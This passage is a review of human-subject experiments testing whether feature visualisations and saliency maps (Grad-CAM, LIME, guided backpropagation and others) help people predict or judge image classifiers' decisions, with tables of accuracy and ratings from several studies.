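| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Reference images of any kind raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by only six or seven percentage points. Even without them, people can guess that a unit responds to the main object, and a rule that always keeps this object visible was right 63% of the time. Accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects.

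These results are encouraging for the practice of showing real examples. In both studies, photographs were at least as useful as optimised images, and finding them requires only a forward pass over a dataset. InceptionV1 is an ordinary classifier, so this result did not depend on networks built to produce misleading optimised images. But with an accuracy of 67%, people who saw real examples often still could not tell which part of an image mattered. Neither study tested the deconvnet reconstructions that Zeiler and Fergus had printed next to their photographs.

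Researchers still use the occlusion task. *VITAL* (2025), for example, used it to evaluate a newer visualisation method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and participants found the transformer harder to interpret. In one comparison, participants did not do significantly better with the optimised images that Zimmermann's group had used than with no images.

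### Predicting the network's answer

For saliency maps, the equivalent task is to predict the network's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers. Half of them also saw saliency maps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

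People who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The gain was less than one photograph out of 14 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought influenced the network. In the group with maps, 84% of these were parts or properties of the object, such as legs or outline, compared with 55% in the group without maps, which more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. Naming more object features is not necessarily an improvement, because a network may depend on contrast or brightness, which a saliency map cannot assign to particular pixels.

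Both groups had difficulty predicting the network's mistakes. Overall, participants predicted the network's response correctly for 79% of the photographs in which it correctly detected the animal, but for only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right for only six of the 14 photographs.

The choice of photographs also affects how good a score of 60.7% is. The network reported an animal in ten of the 14, so someone who predicted an animal every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known that, but even the group with maps did worse than this simple rule.

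In a larger experiment, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested several kinds of map with 1,150 participants in three scenarios. The maps' usefulness varied widely, which suggests that it depends on the situation. According to a summary in a later study by Felix Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers but not for the other two.

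### Deciding whether the network is right

People who use a classifier may only want to know when to reject its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay participants. Everyone saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw one of these aids:

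- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class
- a map from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object and does not use the classifier at all
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

The table gives the share of correct decisions. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to make the network fail.

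| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Maps helped most with unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted these results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best group that saw maps reached 88.8%.

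But the map made without the classifier also raised accuracy to at least six points above the automatic rule. A map can therefore improve people's decisions even if it contains no information about the network, perhaps by directing their attention to the object.

On unaltered photographs of dogs, people with maps did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. Most lay people know little about dog breeds, and the maps often highlighted a large part of the body without showing which detail distinguished the breeds. Similar training images raised accuracy to 82.9%, so real examples again compared well with a more elaborate method, but the mixed results for dogs show that they did not help with every kind of photograph.

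Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They used bird species and hid the class names to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map and said whether they believed the prediction. They believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

In a second task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the 25% expected from guessing.

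The maps may still have been faithful, since an accurate map of a mistaken decision need not reveal the correct answer. When Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had chosen, participants were right for 53.6% of its wrong predictions, so the maps evidently contained some information about the network's choice.

### Satisfaction and predictive success

People's opinions of an explanation can differ from how much it helps them. Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but at 3.5 after seeing their score.

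In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured both opinions and performance. Each of 166 participants, mostly graduates in computing-related subjects, saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the output changes. The participants estimated how often a ResNet-50 correctly classified images from each of 12 classes. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME.

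The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust, so participants' opinions would not have shown that Grad-CAM helped most. The automatic measures would not have shown this either, because guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven, including the deletion score. But Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and because every group saw maps, the experiment cannot show whether any of the methods helped.

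Ratings are more informative when researchers know which opinion is justified. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that revealed its reliance on snow. However, the flaw was unusually obvious, and the experiment had no control group.

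### Why a better-rated map may not be more faithful

In March 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reported ratings by 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. They saw plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image had three maps: one from a normally trained network, one from a network trained on adversarially altered images, and one from a network that was trained the same way but had an extra step to smooth its feature maps. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

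| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

When the students compared the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, and 15% chose the normal network's.

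These ratings compare maps of three different networks, so they can't be used to judge different ways of explaining the same network. If a network's sensitivity is scattered across the image, a noisy gradient map describes it accurately, and a tidier map of a different network does not explain the first network any better.

The students also could only compare a map with the image, not with what the network computed. One student praised the smoothed network's maps because they matched the object better. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that judging maps this way is open to confirmation bias.

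The measured faithfulness changed much less than the ratings, and on Fashion MNIST it hardly changed at all. Trust rose while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten points. The adversarially trained networks resist altered images much better, which could justify more trust, but the students could not see this from the maps.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of these experiments used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared several and found that single units were no easier for people to interpret in models with more parameters, larger training datasets, different architectures or different training methods. InceptionV1's age and size therefore probably do not fully explain its modest results.

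Participants also had little time to learn. Nguyen and colleagues gave them five practice questions, and the HIVE studies of Grad-CAM took an average of seven minutes. An engineer who works with the same network for months might learn to read its maps better. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 77% of the time, but such small groups provide only weak evidence.

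The experimenters' choice of tasks matters too. Alqaraawi's group left out photographs with very high or very low scores because pilot participants had found the high-scoring ones too easy to predict and the low-scoring ones almost impossible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from real use, and suggest testing bird experts who need to identify species. Tests that compare maps with planted flaws do not fill this gap either, if they measure only the maps and not what people notice.

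Few of these prediction tasks included the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient and integrated gradients in a pilot study, but dropped both because the maps were too noisy to help participants.
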